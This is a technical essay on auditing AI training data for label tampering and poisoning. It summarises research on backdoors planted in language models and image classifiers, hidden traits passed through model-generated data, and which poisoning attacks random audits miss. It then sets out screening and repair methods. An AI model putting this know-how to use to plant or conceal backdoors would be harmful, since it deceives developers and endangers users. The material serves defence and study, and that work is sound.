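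The last row of the table shows a more basic problem. In an election, f should be close to zero if officials are honest, because reading a ballot requires little judgement. But in a training set, f includes every honest difference between the recorded labels and the correct ones. A new screen or a stricter vendor can change some batches but not others, and the test will then give the same result as it would for tampering, even if the predictors' errors are unrelated.

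Running the test on older batches that nobody could have altered would show how strong a correlation to expect from honest work. The developer should also keep suspect labels out of the predictors' training data, because a classifier trained on altered labels may learn to reproduce them, which would hide the tampering.

### From a discrepancy to intent

How much a failed test should raise suspicion depends on how common tampering is and how often honest data fail the same test. Suppose tampering affects 1 in 100 training sets, and a test detects it 80% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 5%. After an alarm, the probability of tampering is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.0495), or about 14%. With the 47% false-alarm rate that comes from underestimating honest disagreement by one point, the probability is only about 2%.

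Additional evidence can raise that probability considerably if honest work rarely produces it. These patterns are among the most useful:

| Pattern | Why it suggests intent | Honest explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Extra disagreement on clear items | Ambiguity can't explain it | Hurried or careless work |
| Changes in one direction on one topic | Someone may want the model to behave differently there | A new guideline or shared opinions |
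| Perfect work on planted items and poor work elsewhere | The annotator may have recognised the planted items | The planted items were easier |
| Several annotators give the same unusual wrong answers | They may be working together | They used the same language model or followed the same bad example |
| Labels in the file differ from the original submissions | Someone changed them afterwards | An authorised correction |

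For example, if auditors disagree with 20% of an annotator's ordinary labels, the annotator has about a 1% chance of getting 20 equally difficult planted items all right. An annotator who does so may well have recognised the planted items, but could have been lazy about the rest rather than tampering with them.

None of these patterns proves intent, because a label flipped on purpose looks the same in the file as one entered by someone who misread the item. Carriquiry likewise thought that no single Venezuelan study could show deliberate fraud, although several different tests together could be persuasive. They are more persuasive if their assumptions differ, since tests that rely on the same classifier can all fail for the same reason. To establish intent, investigators need evidence about people, such as access logs, messages, payments or the instructions a vendor gave its annotators. They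 can use the audit to choose which batches, accounts and dates to examine first.

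## Tampering that a random audit sample misses

Investigators can only look for intent once an audit has found something wrong. A random sample can miss tampering because it contains no altered items, or because the altered items it contains look correct. A larger sample is more likely to include an altered item, but it doesn't help the auditor recognise one that looks correct.

### How large a sample must be to include a rare item

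Suppose someone has altered m items in a large set, and auditors check a random share f of it. Each altered item has a chance of 1 − f of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all m stay out is about (1 − f)^m. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to equal 5%, which gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

Unless m is very small, f is close to 3/m.

| Altered items | Share to check | Items to check in a set of 100,000 | Items to check in a set of ten million |
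|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 25,900 | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 | 295,000 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1,190 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 299 | 29,900 |

To keep the same chance of catching a fixed number of altered items, an audit sample has to grow in proportion to the set. An audit of 2,275 labels would usually detect that someone had flipped 2% of the labels in a set, but it has only a 5.5% chance of including any of 250 altered items in a set of ten million.

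At $690 per 1,000 audit labels, checking 119,000 items would cost about $82,000, which a large developer could afford. But the sample would contain only about three of the 250 altered items. If auditors honestly disagree with 10% of labels, the sample would also produce about 11,900 honest disagreements, with a standard deviation of about 100. No test of the disagreement rate could detect three more. The audit would succeed only if an auditor could recognise a single altered item as tampering.

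Stratifying the sample by contributor doesn't reduce the number of items to check unless auditors know whom to suspect. If all 250 altered items came from one contributor who supplied 5,000, auditors would need to check only about 60 of that contributor's items. But without knowing whom to suspect, they have to check 60 items from each of 2,000 contributors, which again makes about 120,000.

### How few poisoned items can be enough

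An attacker may need no more than 250 poisoned items, even in a very large training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 72 language models, trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. This backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

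The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. They averaged 1,680 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). If the clean documents were about as long, the standard training set held about 7 million documents for the smallest model and about 155 million for the largest. For a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned document, auditors would have to read 85,000 documents from the smallest model's set or 1.8 million from the largest model's. At five minutes a document, reading 1.8 million would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Auditors would probably recognise a poisoned document if they reached one, because part of it is gibberish.

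Those documents have no labels, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on example requests and responses. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the result has limits. They tested only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, would survive the later stages. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors.

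In later work, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour, in which an AI agent runs a harmful command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, about 500,000 documents, and then trained the models further on clean data. With one kind of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts. With a rarer trigger, the figure was about 10%. It fell to 1.4% in a single training run that used the rarer trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents. So the backdoor can survive clean training, but 250 documents would probably not be enough to make this behaviour reliable.

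Mild biases seem to fade more than triggered behaviours do. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on web discussions containing planted comments that favoured one of two rivals. In a very small model, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the favoured rival by 18.6 percentage points, but only 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning on clean examples. Larger models kept less than 15% of the original effect, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size.

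The number of poisoned items does not always determine whether an attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden bias in favour of a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which suggests that the percentage mattered. The choice of examples can also matter. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), attacks with the same number of poisoned examples succeeded on between 3% and 80% of triggered inputs, depending on which examples the researchers picked. A figure like 250 therefore shows how few poisoned items can be enough, but a set with fewer is not necessarily safe.

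### Preference data

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the preference labels on pairs whose prompts contained a trigger phrase, so that the model would learn to give harmful answers when the phrase appeared. They first used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the chatbot on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. With DPO, reversing 2% of pairs made a small model answer every triggered test prompt harmfully. When the researchers trained a reward model first, reversing even 5% had little effect on its own.

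Attacks at two stages reinforced each other. When the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning (about 22 examples in a set of 24,500), reversing 1% or less of the preference pairs was enough for the attack to succeed. An auditor would have to check about 3,100 random fine-tuning examples for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 22. Training on clean preference data reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero, so a developer who tested each stage separately could wrongly conclude that neither was dangerous.

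These experiments do not show whether an attacker would need to reverse more pairs in a larger preference set. If the attack depends on the percentage of pairs reversed, a random sample of 149 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one of the reversed 2%. Recognising that pair as tampered with is harder, because the pairs came from HH-RLHF, where a statistical estimate puts the share of wrong labels at 39%, so one more doubtful label would hardly stand out. The same odd phrase in several doubtful pairs would be a much better clue.

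A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a DPO experiment in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured responses that were negative about AI. After training, two models preferred the poisoned response in about 99% of those pairs, but their answers to new prompts only partly reflected this preference.

### A backdoor made only of wrong labels

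An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by changing only the training labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced an attack called FLIP that changes 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels (3%) in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. No training image contains the trigger, a faint pattern that the attacker adds to images later. After training on the changed labels, the model classified 99.7% of truck pictures with the pattern as deer. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

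The attack is weaker in some forms. With a different trigger, a small patch in the corner of the image, Dey and Islam achieved a success rate of 32%, compared with the published 99.9%.

Since 3% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 99 has a 95% chance of including at least one flipped label, and will include about three on average. A picture of a truck labelled "deer" is also easy to recognise as a mistake. A random audit can therefore catch a label-only backdoor much more easily than 250 poisoned documents in a huge collection of text.

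If the developer found three wrong labels, they would know that the set contains errors and have a rough estimate of how many, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 8.6%, or about 300 to 4,300 wrong labels. They would not know that a backdoor exists, what triggers it or who planted it. Data sets that nobody has tampered with often have error rates of this size, and correcting the three labels would leave the other 1,497 in place.

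An auditor might learn more from the pattern of errors. In the truck and deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on pictures of trucks, so three flips found at random would all be on trucks about 65% of the time. If honest mistakes were spread evenly over the ten classes, three of them would fall in the same class only 1% of the time. But honest mistakes often cluster too. Dey and Islam also attacked dogs and cats, which even a model trained on correct labels sometimes confuses. An auditor who found three dogs labelled "cat" might reasonably take them for honest mistakes.

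### What professional inspectors noticed

All these calculations assume that auditors recognise an altered item when they see one. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested this with 48 professional labellers from three companies. They made 16 poisoned sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each using a different published attack on 10% of the images. Three labellers checked each set, viewing every image with its label and judging whether the image was clean.

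| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Altered items the inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 8.3% |
| Both the image and the label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Only the image, leaving the label correct | 5 | More than 86% |

The inspectors also flagged 9.1% of the clean images. In a set where only labels had changed, they would flag about 92 altered images and 82 clean ones. In a set where only images had changed, they would flag at most 14 altered images and the same 82 clean ones, which is hardly better than flagging images at random.

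The study used very small pictures, and inspectors might notice more in larger ones. The figure for label-only changes also comes from a single attack and three people. However, the inspectors knew they were looking for poison, which gave them an advantage over auditors who only relabel items. An auditor who only has to name the object in a slightly altered picture of a frog will write "frog", which agrees with the recorded label. Giving auditors a separate box for reporting anything strange about an item would help.

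If auditors recognise only a fraction s of altered items, the share they have to check rises to

f = (1 − 0.05^(1/m)) / s.

With 250 altered items in a set of ten million and s = 14%, auditors would need to check about 850,000 items for a 95% chance of noticing at least one altered item. They would notice about three altered items and, at the false-alarm rate in Zeng and colleagues' study, wrongly flag about 78,000 clean ones. If s is below 1.2%, the formula gives a share above 100%, so even checking the whole set would not give a 95% chance of noticing an altered item.

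### Poisoned text with correct labels

The same problem arises with text. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) studies backdoors in programs that classify text, such as those that decide whether a film review is positive. The attacker rewrites some training reviews so that they share a feature of style, but each keeps a label that matches its content. The trained program then gives the attacker's chosen label to any review written in that style.

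You and Lowd compared four such attacks on a set of film reviews, poisoning 5% of the training data each time. All four succeeded on more than 80% of triggered reviews. People missed 22% of the poisoned reviews in the crudest attack, which inserted the same odd sentence into every poisoned review. They missed 64% in the subtlest attack, which succeeded on 97% of triggered reviews. The crudest attack scored best on an automatic measure of text quality, so that measure would have been a poor substitute for human readers.

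At a poisoning rate of 5%, a sample of 59 reviews has a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, and about 167 reviews would give the same chance of including one that a reader notices. But those readers were judging whether text looked suspicious. Auditors who only decide whether each review is positive would agree with the recorded labels, so neither the overall disagreement rate nor McNemar's test would reveal the poisoning.

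### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Sometimes no single item contains anything a reader could notice. In subliminal learning, a teacher model generates training data that seems unrelated to one of its traits, and a student model acquires the trait by training on that data. In the best-known example, researchers told a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to favour owls, provided that both models derived from the same base model.

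The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the same model without that training. The amount of transfer depended heavily on the training method, and the first student switched to French far less consistently than its teacher.

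Number sequences are artificial training data, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in eight further tasks, including summaries of news stories. It also describes a method that can identify and prevent the transfer. Draganov and colleagues used ordinary requests and short answers. In one poisoned example, the request is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer given is the correct one, 59. They removed every answer that mentioned the chosen subject or seemed to favour it, but models trained on the rest still developed a preference for it. The preference also passed between models from different companies, though unevenly. One student model named Ronald Reagan as a favourite in 96% of answers, and another in 6%.

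None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues applied to the data stopped the attack reliably. One gave a language model an exact description of how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, and another had a model rewrite every answer. A human auditor would probably do no better. Tests on the trained models sometimes revealed their preference for that subject, but less often when it appeared only after a password.

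Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added parameters. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student model chose wolves in 50% of its answers with the same instructions and 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%.

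However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in a small model after training all its parameters, and finds that the teacher and student need not share their starting parameters or design. LoRA therefore does not fully explain the effect, which remains unpredictable. The effect matters most to developers who train new models on text from their own earlier ones, as Anthropic does, because transfer tends to be stronger between related models.

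Preference labels can also carry traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write several number sequences for each prompt. A judge model told to love a particular animal then chose the best and worst sequences. Training on these choices made the student favour the animal more, and training on the reversed choices made it favour the animal less. The effects were modest, and weaker for pandas than for cats or lions.

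Relabelling can't detect a biased judge when the labels record preferences between lists of random numbers. Auditors have no reason to prefer one list to another, so they would disagree with about half the recorded labels whether or not the judge was biased. Reversing any number of labels would leave the expected disagreement rate at 50%.

An attacker might not need to change or create any labels. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 pairs from 740,000 existing preference pairs and kept every original label. Training on this selection made models more sycophantic, or more misaligned, than training on a random selection did, and the effect could pass to different models. Comparing the selection with the source list would show that 715,000 pairs were missing, but developers routinely discard data for good reasons. It would be more useful to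 rerun the stated selection rule on the full list and see whether it picks the same pairs. The study also presents a method that looks for a hidden trait in the data as a whole, and the method recovered descriptions of the traits in these selections.

### Which kinds of tampering a random audit would notice

The table gives the number of items that each kind of tampering needed in these experiments. Other attackers might need more or fewer.

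| Kind of tampering | Items needed | Is the label visibly wrong? | Would a random audit notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping labels throughout a set | Depends on the goal | Yes, on clear items | Yes, if the sample is large enough |
| Label-only backdoor in images | 1,500 of 50,000 | Usually | It would probably find wrong labels, but not the backdoor |
| Reversed preference pairs with a trigger | 2% of pairs, or 1% or less with help from an earlier stage | Sometimes | It would include some, but they could pass for honest disagreement |
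| Simple backdoor in pretraining text | 250 documents | There is no label, but the text looks odd | Very unlikely in a large set |
| Complex backdoor in pretraining text | 2,500 documents for a weak effect, about 500,000 for a strong one | There is no label, and the text can look ordinary | Unlikely, even if the sample includes one |
| Altered text with correct labels | 5% of reviews | No | Only if auditors also report odd items |
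| Traits passed through model-generated data | Often the whole set | No | No |
| Biased selection of honest preference pairs | 25,000 chosen from 740,000 | No | No |

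## Using a trusted sample to check and repair the remaining labels

A random audit can show that someone has probably altered a training set without showing which labels they altered. In the running example, a sample of 2,275 labels would contain only about 46 of the 1,000 flips. Relabelling all 50,000 items would cost about $34,500 at the rate used earlier. The developer can usually spend less by working in this order:

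1. Freeze the data. The developer stops training on the set, restricts who can edit it, and keeps an untouched copy with its access logs. Repairs go in a new file, because investigators will need the original labels as evidence.
2. Enlarge the audit sample in the batches, vendors or topics where auditors disagreed most.
3. Screen every item with an automatic method that gives each label a suspicion score.
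4. Remove the most suspicious items, or have auditors relabel them.
5. Retrain the model on the repaired set.
6. Test the new model, and draw a new random audit sample from the repaired set.

Security teams follow a similar sequence in other incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a playbook for detecting poisoned training data. According to the group's *Defending AI Systems*, each playbook has steps for triage, containment and recovery.

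### Enlarging the sample where disagreement is high

Suppose the 50,000 labels arrived in 20 batches of 2,500, and the attacker spread the 1,000 flips evenly over four of them. Auditors will disagree with 18% of the labels in those four batches and 10% in the other 16. The original sample contains about 114 labels from each batch. Testing each batch at the 5% level will probably flag three or four of the altered batches, plus about one of the unaltered ones.

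A new sample of 105 labels from each flagged batch has an 80% chance of confirming tampering of this size, and an untampered batch has a 5% chance of failing again. For five flagged batches, the new labels cost about $360. The developer could then relabel all of the four altered batches for $6,900. If the attacker spread the flips over all 20 batches, no batch will stand out, and the developer will have to screen individual items.

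### Comparing each label with those of similar items

Most screening methods start with features, a list of numbers that a model calculates for each item. Similar items get similar lists. The neighbour test scores how suspicious a label is by the share of the item's k nearest neighbours that have a different label. With k = 20, a picture labelled "cat" scores 0.85 if 17 of its neighbours are labelled "dog" and the other 3 "cat".

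The idea dates from 1972. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) used a version of it to protect simple linear classifiers from flipped labels. Later researchers applied it to neural networks, usually using features from the network they had trained on the suspect data.

The prototype test compares an item with whole classes instead of neighbours. The developer averages the features of all items with the same label to get a prototype μ for each class. If f is the item's own list of features, its suspicion score is

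max(f · μ_c) − f · μ_label,

where the maximum is over all classes c and the dot product measures similarity. The score is zero if the item most resembles its own class, and positive if it resembles another class more. Flipped items distort the prototypes, so a trimmed version drops the fifth of each class that is furthest from its prototype and then recalculates the average.

The neighbour test can miss concentrated tampering. If someone reverses every label on one topic, each item's neighbours will have reversed labels too, so all of them will look normal. A random audit would find many disagreements on that topic. The developer could also compare each item only with its nearest audited neighbours, whose labels the attacker did not control.

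### Where the features should come from

Researchers often summarise a screening method's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen altered item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Dey and Islam used AUROC to find out how much the source of the features matters. They used label-only backdoors like the one described earlier, with 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels flipped. Then they ran the same neighbour test on the same labels, using features from different models. These are the results when the attacker wanted dogs with a faint pattern to be classified as cats:

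| Model that supplied the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on the altered labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same design as the first, but trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The first model was almost useless because it had learned to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats. Their features moved towards those of real cats, so their neighbours were also labelled as cats. The third model is not a practical defence, since a developer who has all the correct labels doesn't need to screen them. But it shows that the first model failed because of its training labels, not its design.

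A model's own errors are a poor guide for the same reason, though it is common to flag the items whose labels fit the trained model's predictions worst. To catch 90% of the flipped labels in the dog and cat attack this way, Dey and Islam would have had to delete 29,393 images whose labels had not been flipped. With the trimmed prototype test on DINOv2's features, they would have deleted 2,082.

The advice to use an outside model applies only to methods that compare an item with its label. Activation clustering instead splits each class into two groups and treats one as suspicious. It depends on a separation that training on the poisoned data creates, which an outside model's features lack. Within the class of images labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on those of DINOv2, an outside model.

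### How much data the developer has to delete

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) introduced this label-only attack in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* and tested three defences against it. One defence, SPECTRE, worked well, but the other two failed against two of the paper's three triggers. SPECTRE searches each class for items with statistically unusual features in the model trained on the suspect data.

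Dey and Islam reproduced that success and measured the resulting loss of images and accuracy. Against the attack that made the model classify trucks as deer, they used SPECTRE to delete 20% of every class, or 10,000 images in total. After they retrained the model, the attack worked on 1.0% of trucks with the pattern, and the model classified 90.9% of ordinary images correctly. With the trimmed prototype test, they deleted 2,981 images (6%). The attack then worked on 0.2% of trucks with the pattern, and accuracy was 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a model trained on correct labels.

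The prototype test was less successful on three other pairs of classes:

| Attack | Success without screening | Success after deletion and retraining | Images that could change label without most neighbours disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Car to truck | 99.4% | 24.6% | 72 |
| Cat to dog | 94.4% | 24.4% | 82 |
| Dog to cat | 94.7% | 24.3% | 265 |

Some of the attack's remaining successes are ordinary errors, since even a model trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of dogs with the pattern as cats. SPECTRE did worse on the dog and cat attack, leaving a success rate of 51.3% after deleting 10,000 images.

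The last column suggests that the pairs may differ because some dogs look enough like cats to pass unnoticed under the wrong label, while no truck in the data looks enough like a deer. The evidence for this explanation is one pair with a count of zero, although 28 other pairs in CIFAR-10 also have that count. Among the other three pairs in the table, a higher count did not mean that more of the attack survived.

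### Why a better detection score can give a less safe model

The next table compares five methods on the dog and cat attack. All five used DINOv2's features, and for each one Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 images it ranked as most suspicious. Confident Learning, a standard way to find label errors, compares labels with a classifier's predicted probabilities.

| Method | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
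|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test, adjusted for degree of similarity | 0.971 | 56.9% |
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Trimmed prototype test | 0.951 | 25.7% |
| Prototype test | 0.951 | 23.0% |

The two methods with the lowest AUROC produced the safest models. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but the developer deletes only the labels at the top. Even with an AUROC of 0.967, the average flipped label ranks below about 1,600 of the 48,500 honest ones, more than the total number of flips. A method can have a slightly lower AUROC and still put many more flipped labels near the top.

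Even on a measure that concentrates on the top of the ranking, the best-scoring method did not always produce the safest model. The trimmed prototype test found more of the flipped labels than the plain version, but the resulting model was slightly less safe. Which labels the developer removes can matter as much as how many, so the developer has to judge a screening method by the safety of the retrained model.

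An attacker who knows how the developer will score the labels can choose flips that look normal, which greatly weakens the prototype test.

All these experiments used small images in ten classes, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2 was also unusually well suited to them, because a simple neighbour rule based on its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly. DINOv2 might do much worse on medical scans or factory parts. A developer could test this in advance by flipping some labels in a trusted batch and checking how many the method finds.

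Preference labels would need different features, because two conversations on the same subject can have different labels if the better response comes first in one and second in the other. One option is to describe each pair by the difference between its two responses' features, but Dey and Islam's experiments do not show whether that would work.

### Using the audit sample to set the threshold

A suspicion score is useful only with a threshold, and the audit sample can help set one. The developer calculates scores for 1,000 trusted items and chooses the threshold that 50 of them exceed. About 5% of honest labels in the rest of the set should then exceed it too.

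Dey and Islam tried this with the prototype test on the dog and cat attack. With a threshold that 5% of trusted items exceeded, the test flagged 3,607 images, including 92% of those with flipped labels. Allowing only 2% of trusted items to exceed the threshold reduced the share of flips caught to 74%. A fixed threshold of 0.5 had flagged only three images.

At the 5% setting, about 1,380 of the flagged labels were flips and 2,220 were honest. Deleting them all would be quick, but many of the honest ones are probably unusual examples the model could learn from. Having auditors relabel all 3,607 would keep those examples and cost about $2,500. The developer should mix in some unflagged items so that auditors do not expect every recorded label to be wrong.

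Dey and Islam tested only deletion. They suggest trying relabelling next because, beyond a certain point, deleting more of the flipped labels hardly reduced the attack's success.

Either repair would leave about 120 flipped labels, or 0.2% of the set. A new random audit could confirm that most of the tampering was gone, but it could not detect so few flipped labels.

### Retraining and testing

The developer should retrain from a version of the model that was never trained on the altered labels, since further training on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. Testing the retrained model is harder for a developer than it was for Dey and Islam, who knew the trigger and could measure how often it worked. Ordinary accuracy is a poor test, because the backdoor barely lowered it.

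The developer can check where the old and new models give different answers to the same inputs, especially on topics where auditors found many wrong labels. The developer can also search for a trigger directly. Neural Cleanse, an older tool for image classifiers, looks for a small pattern that pushes many clean images into the same class. Neither test can rule out a trigger. The developer should also keep some trusted items out of both screening and training to use as a fair test.

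### How clean the trusted sample has to be

Many defences against poisoning require a small set of clean examples. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when a few bad examples get into that set.

| Purpose of the defence | Bad examples in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Detected 99.95% | Detected 3.1% |
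| Removing a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success 12.6% | Attack success 81.8% |
| Training despite 20% random label flips | 20 of 100 | Accuracy 91.2% | Accuracy 81.8% |

A developer should not assume that an audit sample is accurate enough to repair the remaining labels. If a single auditor mislabels 10% of items, the developer should combine several auditors' labels before using them for repairs.

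An audit sample can still contain tampered images or texts after auditors replace its labels, because the items come from the suspect file. If 1% of the images contain a trigger, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Defences that need clean items as well as correct labels are safer with a trusted set collected from another source.

When no other source is available, the developer can try to extract a clean subset from the suspect data. Meta-Sift, a method proposed by Zeng and colleagues, searches for the split where a model trained on one part of the data does worst on the other. If poisoned items differ from clean ones, this split should separate the two. Checking every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each item a weight that places it somewhere between the two parts and adjusts the weights gradually. In Zeng and colleagues'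 tests, the selected subsets contained no poisoned items under a wide range of attacks. The method could fail if an attacker made poisoned items similar enough to clean ones.

### Growing a small clean set

A more recent approach starts with a few trusted items and gradually adds others. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MISF*, train a first model on a small clean subset and on artificial images of each class. The model then predicts a label for every item in the suspect set. An item joins the clean set if the prediction matches its recorded label and the model is confident, as measured by the Gini impurity,

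1 − Σ pₖ²,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. A prediction of 95% for one class and 5% for another has an impurity of about 0.1, while a 60–40 prediction has 0.48. The method retrains the model on the newly accepted items and repeats the process. It stops when the model has become less certain about more than half of the items it accepted earlier, and flags everything still outside the clean set.

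Chen and colleagues tested the method on satellite images and pictures of pets. With 20% of labels wrong at random, it found 99.3% of the errors and wrongly flagged 6.9% of correct labels. An earlier method called Cola, which also grows a clean set, found 94.5% but wrongly flagged only 1.5%. When 40% of labels were wrong and the errors were concentrated between particular classes, Cola found 58% of the errors, compared with 98% for the new method.

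When tampering is rare, the number of honest labels flagged by mistake may matter more. If the first set of rates also held in the running example, the new method would flag about 990 of the 1,000 flips, along with 3,400 honest labels. Cola would flag 945 flips and about 740 honest labels, so the auditors would have less than half as many items to relabel with Cola.

Some methods need no trusted items. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) record how badly the model fits each item throughout training. They then break each record into its component frequencies and look for items with unusual patterns. In their tests, the method detected at least 95.5% of poisoned items and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of honest ones. It worked on images, audio and text. But the researchers were looking for items that contained a trigger, so the results may not carry over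 to attacks that change only labels.

### Testing features against a clean reference set

A developer can also test whether a suspect set as a whole differs from a clean one. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which starts by measuring how odd an item is, such as by its distance from the centre of its labelled class. The item's p-value is the share of items, including itself, that are at least as odd. If four of 99 reference items are at least as odd as a new item, its p-value is 5/100, or 5%.

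If the new item comes from the same source as the reference items, its p-value will be above 5% at least 95% of the time. The full test applies this 5% threshold twice, once using the clean set and once using the suspect set. If the two sets are independent and honest, an item should pass both times in at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of cases. A much lower rate is evidence of poisoning.

The proof guarantees less than the paper's title suggests. Against an attacker with unlimited computing power, it guarantees only that detection will be better than guessing. It also covers only attacks that alter existing items to plant a trigger, not those that add new items. In experiments on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, Esfandiari and colleagues achieved error rates within about a percentage point of the best existing method. Like the keyed tests described earlier, this test can raise a false alarm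 when the data have changed for a reason other than tampering, such as a new camera.

### Weighting each source by its distance from trusted data

If several vendors supply labels, the developer can give less weight to those whose data look unlike the trusted sample. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure the distance between source i and the trusted data as

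dᵢ = max |errorᵢ(h) − error_trusted(h)|,

where the maximum is over all the classifiers h that the developer might train. The distance is large if some classifier does well on one set and badly on the other. To estimate it, they reverse the labels of one set and train a single classifier on both. If the classifier can fit both sets, the original labels must follow different rules.

They then choose a weight αᵢ for each source, with weights adding up to 1, to minimise

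Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the number of items from source i. The first term favours sources close to the trusted data. The second favours spreading the weight over many items, and λ sets the balance between the two. A very large λ amounts to trusting everyone equally, and a very small one puts all the weight on the closest source.

In one experiment, the task was to recognise positive reviews of each of 957 Amazon products, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of every other product. The average error was 28.9% with weighting, 30.1% with only the trusted reviews and 31.2% with all reviews counted equally. Another experiment divided animal photographs among 59 untrusted sources and one trusted source of 500 images. When 50 of the 59 untrusted sources were corrupt, weighting clearly beat using all the data equally in 468 of 510 comparisons and was never clearly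 worse.

The method works best against sources with bad labels throughout. If a vendor flips 2% of its labels, any classifier's error rate can change by at most 2 percentage points. With 100 trusted items and an error rate of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the flips would be undetectable. Newer methods, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, score individual items, so they are better suited to a source that is mostly honest.

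### Correcting for an estimated pattern of errors

Another approach leaves the wrong labels in place and adjusts the training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, estimate one confusion matrix C for the whole set instead of one for each annotator. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the probability that an item whose true class is i has the recorded label j. They first train a classifier on the untrusted labels, so that it learns to predict recorded labels, mistakes included. Then they estimate Cᵢⱼ by averaging the classifier's predicted probability of label j over the trusted items of class i.

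Suppose the matrix has the error rates from the earlier example, with 30% of toxic messages and 5% of harmless ones mislabelled. If a new model gives a message an 80% chance of being toxic, the chance that its recorded label is "toxic" should be

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 57%.

Training compares this 57% with the recorded labels, so the model can match them without lowering its estimate that the message is toxic.

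Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the labels trusted. They changed between 0% and 100% of the other labels to a different class. The average error across these levels was 6.6% with the correction, 53.3% without it and 39.6% when they trained only on the trusted labels. On film reviews, the corresponding figures were 25.2%, 49.2% and 36.9%.

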